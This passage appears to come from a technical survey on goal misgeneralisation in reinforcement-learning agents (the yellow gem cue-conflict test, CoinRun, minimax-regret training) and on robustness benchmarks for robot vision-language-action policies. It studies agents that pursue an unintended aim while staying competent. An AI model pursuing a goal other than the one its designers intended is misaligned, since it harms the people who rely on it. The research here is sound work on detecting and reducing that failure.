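The experiment with the yellow gem and the red line is a cue-conflict test. Two cues that always went together in training now point to different objects, and the tester records which object the agent reaches first. The 89% figure comes from 102 episodes, excluding those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The result suggests that the agent had learned to go to yellow objects rather than to lines.

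Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with that reading, which is that the agent often cannot see the line and so can hardly choose it. The game shrinks its 512 × 512 picture to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

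They rebuilt the test with 5 × 5 mazes, clearly visible objects and pure colours. The new mazes had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training then took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train many agents. The paper reports training "over 1,000" agents, and the groups it describes add up to 1,012 (five groups of 100 and one of 512). It also reports more than 10 million test episodes, of which 5.6 million came from the largest group, where 512 agents each played 1,000 levels for each of 11 pairs of objects.

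Their explanation is that each agent learned to detect the goal mainly through one of the image's three colour channels (red, green and blue). Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those channels, and an agent can use either:

| Channel the agent uses | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
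| Green | Sees only the gem | Sees both |

An agent that sees only the gem goes to it, which looks like a preference for colour, while an agent that sees both objects can choose the line, which looks like a preference for shape. With the game's textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. This would make sense if most agents used the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the background colours favoured that channel, and when they made the backgrounds black, the results for the red and green lines became much more alike.

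In another test, agents chose between a red line and a green line, which directly showed which colour channel they preferred. On black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly, although only their random seeds differed. An agent's choice in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the gem to the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel carries any signal. They expected no goal misgeneralisation, but when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between the two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this result.

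### Designing a cue-conflict test

The tester first has to check that both objects are visible in the images the policy receives. Testing each object on its own also helps. If an agent never reaches a red line even when nothing else is there, its choosing the gem over the line doesn't show how it weighs colour against shape.

To set a baseline for the measure, Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed an invisible object in mazes with a yellow line. The agent stepped on the object first about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they treat 80% as a full preference. An agent with no preference scores 50%, so 65% is halfway between no preference and a full one.

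Plotting each agent's preference against its average episode length separates what the agent aims for from how skilled it is. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, while one moving at random takes 96. An agent that picks the gem 80% of the time in 4 steps is therefore pursuing it. If an agent takes 90 steps, close to the random average, it has lost its skill at reaching objects.

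One training run isn't enough either. Of the 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. A study with five training runs would have about a 1% chance of including an agent like that.

A single pair of objects is also too narrow to support a general claim about colour and shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects in 8 × 8 mazes. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if either. The preferences were fairly consistent. Object scores based on three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

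They found that shape usually outweighed colour, the reverse of the result in the yellow gem experiment. They also fitted a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. The model estimates how strongly each feature of a training goal makes agents pursue other objects that share it. For the features that appeared in training goals, the estimates were:

| Shape | Strength | Colour | Strength |
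|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 | Blue | 4.8 |
| Ring | 6.1 | Red | 4.5 |
| Plus | 6.1 | Black | 1.6 |
| Diamond | 3.5 | | |

Even within this study, whether colour is preferred to shape depends on the objects, since blue and red are stronger than the diamond shape. Black may be weak because the maze walls are also black. A tester should therefore report "preferred a yellow gem to a red line" rather than "prefers colour to shape".

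Training history matters as well. Brown and Young trained some agents on one goal and then another, and the agents continued to value features of the first goal that the second lacked. A tester who knows only the last stage of training could therefore miss the source of a preference. Brown and Young used only one random seed for each training sequence, though the many related sequences partly make up for this.

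### How much variety training needs

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many training levels must separate the intended goal, reaching the cheese, from the wrong one, going to the corner. They call these distinguishing levels. An agent that goes to the corner also reaches the cheese when the cheese is there, but usually loses reward when it is elsewhere.

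Suppose a share α of training levels is distinguishing and returns range from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong aim perfectly loses at most α on average. With α = 1%, it still earns at least 99% of what is possible. Training that stops within 1% of the best return could therefore produce this agent.

In the experiments, with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, about 10% of the levels had to be distinguishing ones in two of the three grid games, one with cheese in a corner and the other with keys and chests. In the third, where a dish marked the cheese's usual place, 1% was enough. These thresholds, like the 2% in CoinRun, are specific to the game and training set-up.

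Abdel Sadek and colleagues then compared this with training that seeks out levels with high regret. The regret of policy π in level θ is the best possible expected return minus the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A competent agent that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. Choosing high-regret levels therefore shows the agent more of the levels that expose its mistake, and nobody has to identify the wrong aim in advance. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were of this distinguishing kind. The strongest method also edited levels and used a program to calculate the best possible return. It was robust in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

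That program is rarely available outside simple games. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated the best return there. The approach also assumes that the trainer can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them.

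The diagnostic map is useful even if the training stays the same. It covers 122 levels that differ only in the position of the cheese, with the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, and colours each position by the agent's return. This shows how far from the corner the agent still finds the cheese, which an average over all positions doesn't show.

Researchers have tried other remedies. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the correct goal when it kept learning on the changed levels without reward information. Because the agent trained on those levels, the result isn't zero-shot. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a planning agent can reduce the problem by using a separate estimator to reject unsuitable targets before pursuing them.

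### Whether the learned aim is wrong

A common objection is that training did not determine which aim was right. If every reward came from a yellow line, "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fit the evidence equally well. Calling either one a misgeneralisation assumes that the designer's preferred reading is the natural one.

For colour and shape, the objection is largely correct. Langosco and colleagues call the agent's choice of the yellow gem goal misgeneralisation only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". They describe the aim in their CoinRun and maze environments as underspecified, so the outcome depends on the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

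The objection is weaker for CoinRun. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, but the reward is for reaching the coin, wherever it is. An agent that runs past the coin in testing therefore gets less reward under the same reward function it was trained on. The policy of going to the coin is also optimal in both training and testing, so the test meets Irpan and Song's condition for fairness.

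In both cases, "wrong" means "not what the designer intended" and doesn't imply that the agent reasoned badly. The designer still needs to know about the mismatch, because an agent that collects yellow things is no use to someone who wanted lines. If the training data fit more than one aim, the obvious fix is to add training levels that distinguish the intended aim from the others. A tester can write down the intended aim before running the test so that the verdict doesn't depend on hindsight.

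A failure may also come from a mixture of goals rather than a single wrong aim. The online essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* contrasts an AI that cares about making people happy but pursues this in a terrible way with one whose helpful behaviour in training came from a balance of other goals. The CoinRun agent may be a small example of such a mixture, since it mostly ran right but still collected the coin more often than it would have by chance.

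## What recent suites have found and how training changes the results

The robot suites of 2025 and 2026 report separate scores for each factor of variation across many policies. The results show which changes are hardest and how training affects a policy's pattern of scores across factors. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models trained only on demonstrations, though a few were also trained on reward.

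### The original LIBERO-Plus results

In October 2025, Fei and colleagues published scores for ten models that succeed on 76% to 98% of standard LIBERO tasks. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell when one factor changed. The first column averages the published drops of all ten models.

| Factor | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 19 | 91 |
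| Robot starting pose | 60 | 45 | 88 |
| Image noise | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Instruction wording | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Background | 23 | 3 | 65 |

The order is somewhat uncertain, because half of the ten models are OpenVLA or versions built on it, and because the spread between models on most factors is larger than the spread between the factor averages.

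Some of the spread in the camera row comes from differences in which cameras the policies use. The camera factor moves only the camera that watches the scene from outside, and some policies also receive images from a camera on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT uses both and succeeded in 59.7% of cases with a new viewpoint, while a version trained without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of cases using the wrist view alone. A high camera score can therefore mean that the policy has a second view that the test doesn't change. But the wrist camera didn't help with every factor, and the version without it did slightly better with new starting poses (43.7% against 37.2%).

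The single layout score covers two changes, adding irrelevant objects and moving the target, so it doesn't show which one lowered a model's performance. Several models performed only slightly worse with added objects but much worse when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that these models have learned where the target usually is.

LIBERO-Plus also sorts its variants into five difficulty levels. A variant is level 1 if four chosen models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA) all complete it, level 2 if three do, and so on up to level 5 if none does. The levels reflect how hard the variants were for those four models in 2025, not how large each change is. UniVLA completes only 1.8% of the camera variants, so at most about 1.8% of them can be level 1, however slightly the camera moves. Chance also affects which level a variant gets. If each model had an even chance of completing a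 variant and tried it once, the variant would land in level 1 or level 5 one time in eight.

Scores have risen since then. The best of the original models succeeded in 46.2% of the final suite's cases with a new starting pose and 65.1% with a new camera viewpoint. In the 2026 comparison published with ΔWAM, π0.5 reaches 77.5% and 75.4%. Starting pose and camera viewpoint are still the two weakest factors for π0.5, but ΔWAM scores lowest on layout and Leap-VLA on lighting.

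### Instructions that the policies ignore

The small drop when instructions are reworded doesn't necessarily show that the model understands them, because it may be ignoring them. Fei and colleagues tested this by giving OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO's object tasks, where the robot puts a named item in a basket, and fell substantially only on the long tasks.

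They then kept the scene the same but changed the instruction and the success condition from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce. The models' success rates fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object. The models had coped with new wording largely because they made little use of the instructions.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same behaviour in *LIBERO-PRO*, another extension of LIBERO. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the robot still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket. When they removed the salad dressing, the robot reached for the empty spot.

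These results depend partly on the tasks. If a training scene always comes with the same instruction, a policy can work out the task from the picture. *VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a suite in which the instruction matters more. A wrong or missing instruction reduced the paper's baseline model's performance by 28% on LIBERO and by 52% to 64% on the easiest level of VLA-Arena. A LIBERO score on reworded instructions therefore mainly measures whether unfamiliar text disrupts a policy. Testing whether the policy follows instructions requires changing the goal.

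### Two or more changes at once

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair. They left out wording because the policy's scores on it were misleading. Their measure of interaction looks different from the product rule but is closely related to it. With $s_0$, $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_{AB}$ for the success rates without changes, with each change alone and with both, and $S$ for the sum of the four, they calculate

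$$\Delta = \frac{s_{AB}}{S} - \frac{s_A + s_{AB}}{S}\cdot\frac{s_B + s_{AB}}{S} = \frac{s_0\,s_{AB} - s_A\,s_B}{S^2}$$

Multiplying out the first form gives the second, so Δ is negative exactly when $s_{AB}$ is below $s_A s_B / s_0$, the value predicted by the product rule.

The size of Δ is hard to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97.1% of the time without changes, 59.7% with a new viewpoint and 37.2% with a new starting pose, so the product rule predicts 22.9% with both changes. If the actual rate were 15%, Δ would be between −0.02 and 0, although the policy would succeed a third less often than predicted. The difference between the actual and predicted rates, $s_{AB} - s_A s_B / s_0$, is easier to understand and needs no extra data.

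Fei and colleagues report consistently negative values, so pairs of changes did more damage than the product rule predicts. In Factor World, by contrast, most pairs were hardly worse than the more harmful change alone. This may be because the Factor World policies trained in environments where the factors varied, while OpenVLA-OFT trained on nearly fixed scenes. One policy is limited evidence for Fei and colleagues' conclusion that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable".

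More recent models also do badly under combined changes. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 vision-language-action models on three selected combinations. The mean robustness score fell from 16.5 to 2.9 as the combinations went from one category of change to three. The drop doesn't show whether the changes interact, because several independent changes would also lower the score.

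### Where the suites agree

LIBERO-PRO varies the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on it. VLA-Arena has 170 tasks in 11 groups, each with three levels. Policies train only on level 0, level 1 makes moderate changes and level 2 makes larger ones. The experimenter can also replace up to four words or phrases in the instruction, or perturb the images.

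| Change | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-PRO | VLA-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same task | Second-smallest average drop | Conflicting statements | Little effect in most groups |
| New goal | Almost no successes | Almost no successes | Almost no successes for most models |
| Target moved | Large drop | No successes beyond a certain distance | No separate test |
| Camera moved | Largest average drop | No test | Larger drop than for light and colour |
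| Image noise | Third-largest average drop | No test | Lowest scores, but with all other image changes present |

In all three suites, policies do worst when the right action changes, which happens when the instruction names another goal or the target is somewhere else. ★-Gen calls these behavioural changes, and a policy that repeats a familiar movement will fail them. Changes that leave the right movement the same, such as a new background, usually do less harm.

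Camera viewpoint is the main exception. The same movements would still work, but everything appears in a different part of the image, so a policy that has learned to map image positions to movements will choose the wrong ones.

LIBERO-PRO makes conflicting statements about the effect of new wording. The introduction describes severe sensitivity to small changes in wording, while the results section reports apparent stability and attributes it to overfitting. The experiments with random letters fit the second account better.

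### Where construction explains the disagreements

The suites seem to give conflicting results on position. π0 succeeds in about 70% of LIBERO-Plus layout variants, but on LIBERO-PRO's goal tasks, π0 and OpenVLA never succeed once the objects have moved, while π0.5 succeeds in 38% of episodes. The LIBERO-Plus figure includes variants that add irrelevant objects without moving the target. Results also depend on how far the objects move. Zhou and colleagues moved them step by step and found that OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 units, while π0.5 continued to succeed until about 0.4. Depending on the distance chosen, a tester could therefore report that π0.5 handles new positions or that it fails completely.

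Results for distractors also differ between suites. π0-FAST lost little in LIBERO-Plus when extra objects appeared, but it lost most of its success at level 1 of the static distractor tasks in VLA-Arena. LIBERO-Plus picks its extra objects at random from a set of 416, while VLA-Arena uses a few that look similar to the target. A policy that knows roughly what the target looks like can ignore a random object, but it needs to discriminate more finely to tell the target from a similar one.

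VLA-Arena's image changes are cumulative. Level V1 changes the lighting, V2 adds new object colours, V3 also moves the camera, and V4 also adds noise. The drop in success from V3 to V4 measures the effect of noise on a policy that already faces the other three changes. Success was lowest at V4, as expected for a level that includes all the changes, so this result doesn't show that noise is the hardest single change. *LIBERO-Plus* tested noise alone and found that it reduced success less than a new viewpoint did.

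The task levels also mix several kinds of change, since Level 1 can mean more objects, new versions of familiar objects or new combinations, depending on the group. The survey *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026) notes that many benchmarks vary task complexity and scene structure together, which makes the source of difficulty hard to identify. VLA-Arena's levels are still useful for comparing models. According to the abstract of its later conference version, *VLA-Arena*, models change rank between levels, so a ranking on familiar tasks doesn't predict the ranking on harder ones.

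Even two users of the same suite may calculate their averages differently. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 episodes per task. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) runs 20, or 200 for each kind of change within a group of ten tasks. Its mean leaves out changes to the surroundings, so it can't be compared directly with a mean that covers all five kinds of change.

### Evidence from real robots

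Gao and colleagues ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots across 14 of ★-Gen's axes, in one case study with open-source models and an open dataset and another with a two-armed robot and longer tasks. They report that open-source vision-language-action models often struggle with semantic changes, despite pretraining on text from the internet. Wording was one of the mildest factors in LIBERO-Plus, but ★-Gen's semantic axes test more than rewording. They include references such as "the object in the sink" and questions of general knowledge. If the scene also allows several tasks, the policy can't reliably succeed by ignoring the instruction.

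*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tests policies on a low-cost real-robot platform, with five runs per task. SmolVLA, π0 and π0.5 did about as well with new colours and shapes as on the training tasks, but none of the policies did well with a new number of repetitions. The demonstrations showed the robot shaking a pepper pot once or three times, and in the test it had to shake the pot twice.

Two shakes is between one and three, so this is interpolation on an ordered factor, which Kirk and colleagues rank among the easiest tests. Their ranking doesn't account for what the policy has to remember. The pot may look the same before and after one shake, in which case a policy without memory has no basis for choosing whether to continue. The failure would then come from missing information, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

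### Reinforcement learning and imitation, axis by axis

Liu, Gao and colleagues' *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared two ways of training OpenVLA to put an object on a plate with a simulated robot arm. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further to imitate demonstrations. They used 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, because adding more brought no further improvement. The second was PPO, starting from a version of the model trained on 140 demonstrations. The PPO reward was 1.0 for placing the object and 0.1 for grasping and holding it.

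Training used 16 table appearances, 16 kinds of object, and varied positions for the object and plate. The tests changed what the robot saw (vision), which objects or words the task involved (semantics), or the positions and movements (execution). Scores are success rates averaged over three training runs. The last two columns give the retained fraction.

| Test | Imitation | PPO | Imitation retained | PPO retained |
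|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 0.781 | 0.938 | – | – |
| New table | 0.719 | 0.844 | 92% | 90% |
| Strong image disturbance | 0.505 | 0.667 | 65% | 71% |
| New object | 0.453 | 0.714 | 58% | 76% |
| New wording | 0.672 | 0.891 | 86% | 95% |
| New object and plate positions | 0.568 | 0.807 | 73% | 86% |
| New robot starting pose | 0.339 | 0.797 | 43% | 85% |
| Object moves during the episode | 0.286 | 0.745 | 37% | 79% |
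| Average of 5 vision tests | 0.64 | 0.77 | 82% | 82% |
| Average of 7 semantics tests | 0.54 | 0.73 | 69% | 78% |
| Average of 3 execution tests | 0.40 | 0.78 | 51% | 83% |

PPO was already 16 percentage points ahead under training conditions, although Liu and colleagues describe the two policies as comparable there. Comparing only test scores therefore exaggerates PPO's advantage in generalisation. The fraction of training performance that each policy retained still supports the paper's main conclusion, that PPO brought no extra robustness to visual changes, a moderate amount to semantic changes and a large amount to execution changes.

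PPO's advantage in execution plausibly comes from training on a wider range of states. The demonstrations follow the motion planner's paths, so the cloned policy's training data rarely include the arm anywhere else. PPO makes mistakes during training and has to recover from them, and Liu and colleagues found that it visited a wider part of the workspace and a greater variety of gripper angles. Neither policy trained on episodes that began with an unusual arm pose, so the test contexts were equally new to both, but the states within those contexts were probably more familiar to PPO.

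PPO's semantic advantage is partly an advantage in execution, because PPO had mainly become better at handling objects and only slightly better at recognising which one the instruction meant. With a new object, the cloned policy grasped the right object in 82% of episodes and PPO in 88%. But the cloned policy completed the task in only 55% of the episodes with a correct grasp, compared with 82% for PPO. Liu and colleagues saw the cloned policy trying to grasp an object it was already holding. When two familiar objects stood on the table, the two policies picked the one named in the instruction almost equally often (80% and 82%), but PPO completed more episodes (75% against 62%).

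The study covers one simple simulated task, with demonstrations generated by a program. Human demonstrations, which vary more and may include corrections, could narrow the gap. The result also depends on the algorithm, since GRPO and DPO, two methods common in training language models, did worse than PPO. PPO needed about 42 hours on one high-end graphics processor. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the extra computation as a trade-off for the robustness of reinforcement learning, and looks for a way to combine it with offline supervision that needs less computation.

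### When reward leaves the profile unchanged

LIBERO-Plus contains a counterexample. RIPT-VLA adds a stage of reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT. The table gives success rates on the final suite for four models: OpenVLA-OFT, RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together, and that joint version after further training on LIBERO-Plus data.

| Factor | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | Joint training | Joint training, then LIBERO-Plus data |
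|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Robot starting pose | 31.9 | 31.2 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Instruction wording | 79.5 | 77.6 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 93.3 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 73.5 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 74.2 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Total | 69.6 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 79.5 |

RIPT-VLA's profile is almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's, even for the starting pose, where PPO raised success by 46 percentage points in Liu and colleagues' study. This may be because Liu and colleagues varied the tables, objects and positions during training, whereas standard LIBERO scenes hardly vary. Another possible reason is that OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded in 97.1% of standard tasks before reinforcement learning began. RIPT-VLA's algorithm discards starting situations in which every attempt succeeds or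 every attempt fails, so few would have remained for training.

Reward training and a near-perfect score on the base benchmark don't guarantee generalisation. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, scores 8.0% on VLA-GAUGE's test of new tasks, second to last among 12 models. There is no matching version trained without reward, so this result can't show whether reinforcement learning helped or hurt.

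### Training on the suite's own changes

The last column of the table shows the effect of training on the same kinds of change as the test. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful episodes with new viewpoints, lighting, backgrounds, wording, noise and irrelevant objects. After training on these episodes, the total rose by 11.6 points. When each factor is weighted by its number of test cases, the camera factor accounts for about half of that gain.

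The team kept the training and test variants separate, but the two sets are close; the training viewpoints, for example, differ from the test viewpoints by 5 degrees. The camera score of 92.8% after this training shows that the policy can handle viewpoints near ones it has practised, while the 55.6% before training measured how it coped with viewpoints it had never practised. Both measurements are valid, but a leaderboard that lists them together should identify which policies trained on the suite's data.

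The training data varied six factors but not the seventh, the robot's starting pose. The score for starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, which was still by far the lowest of the seven and below OpenVLA-OFT's 31.9%.

Fei and colleagues' method of making the data helps explain the omission. They replayed the actions from the original demonstrations in the altered scenes and kept the episodes that succeeded. This works when the right movement stays the same, as with new lighting. If the target or the arm starts somewhere else, the old actions will often miss. The method is good for training a policy to ignore irrelevant changes but can't easily teach it new movements. The data also contained no moved targets, so the gain in layout may come mostly from handling irrelevant objects better.

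A total score hides these differences. ABot-M0, the policy evaluated in *RoboSeed*, has almost the same total without this extra training, but it does much worse with new viewpoints (65.7% against 92.8%) and much better with new starting poses (60.8% against 30.3%). A buyer may reasonably prefer the specially trained policy if they expect the camera to move only within the range of the training data, but a researcher can learn more from ABot-M0 about how well a method generalises to unfamiliar changes.

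Training on one change at a time may not carry over to combinations of changes. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus data, it gained 10.9 points under a selected combination of changes. It gained 31.8 points when they instead used data aimed at its diagnosed weaknesses, with fewer successful episodes in the training data. The test scenarios were held back from training, but the targeted data matched them more closely than the LIBERO-Plus data did. The comparison supports collecting data for the conditions in which a policy fails, but it doesn't show that the policy would also do better under other combinations.

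Information supplied at test time can also change a profile. *StellaVLA* (2026) presents a policy that receives one demonstration of the target task before it starts, with no further training. Its mean success on VLA-Arena is 0.84, 0.62 and 0.43 at the three levels, against 0.69, 0.38 and 0.26 for π0.5. The comparison is uneven because π0.5 gets no demonstration. Even with the demonstration, the *StellaVLA* policy hardly ever completes the long tasks beyond level 0. *StellaVLA* attributes this to the demonstration being fixed, so it can't show the robot how to replan after something goes wrong.

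### When improving one axis harms another

VLA-Arena includes a direct test of adding harder training data. Zhang and colleagues trained π0 either on level 0 alone or on levels 0 and 1, with the same number of training steps:

| Tasks and training data | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles, level 0 only | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Fixed obstacles, levels 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
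| Moving distractors, level 0 only | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Moving distractors, levels 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Unseen objects, level 0 only | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Unseen objects, levels 0 and 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The added data greatly improved success on level 1 in all three groups. On level 2, success with moving distractors doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the data did not improve level 2 is too pessimistic for that group. With unseen objects, success on level 2 fell from 0.16 to 0.02. Level 2 uses entirely new categories of object, while level 1 uses new examples of familiar ones. Training on more mugs and bottles evidently didn't prepare the policy for other kinds of object and may have made it more specialised.

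Training on several tasks together can have a similar drawback. In MAGICAL, it reduced behavioural cloning's Colour score on FindDupe, where colour is task-relevant, from 0.60 to 0.31. Compared with the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained separately on each group of tasks, the joint version gained 4.0 points on lighting and 2.8 on noise but lost 10.2 on starting pose and 5.5 on layout. Its total fell by only 1.7 points.

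Neither comparison identifies the cause of these losses. With a fixed amount of training, the policy may get less practice on each task, or the shared network may learn mainly features that suit most of the tasks. A developer can test the first explanation by training for longer. A retrained policy needs a complete new profile, because retesting only the axis that the new training was meant to improve would miss these losses.
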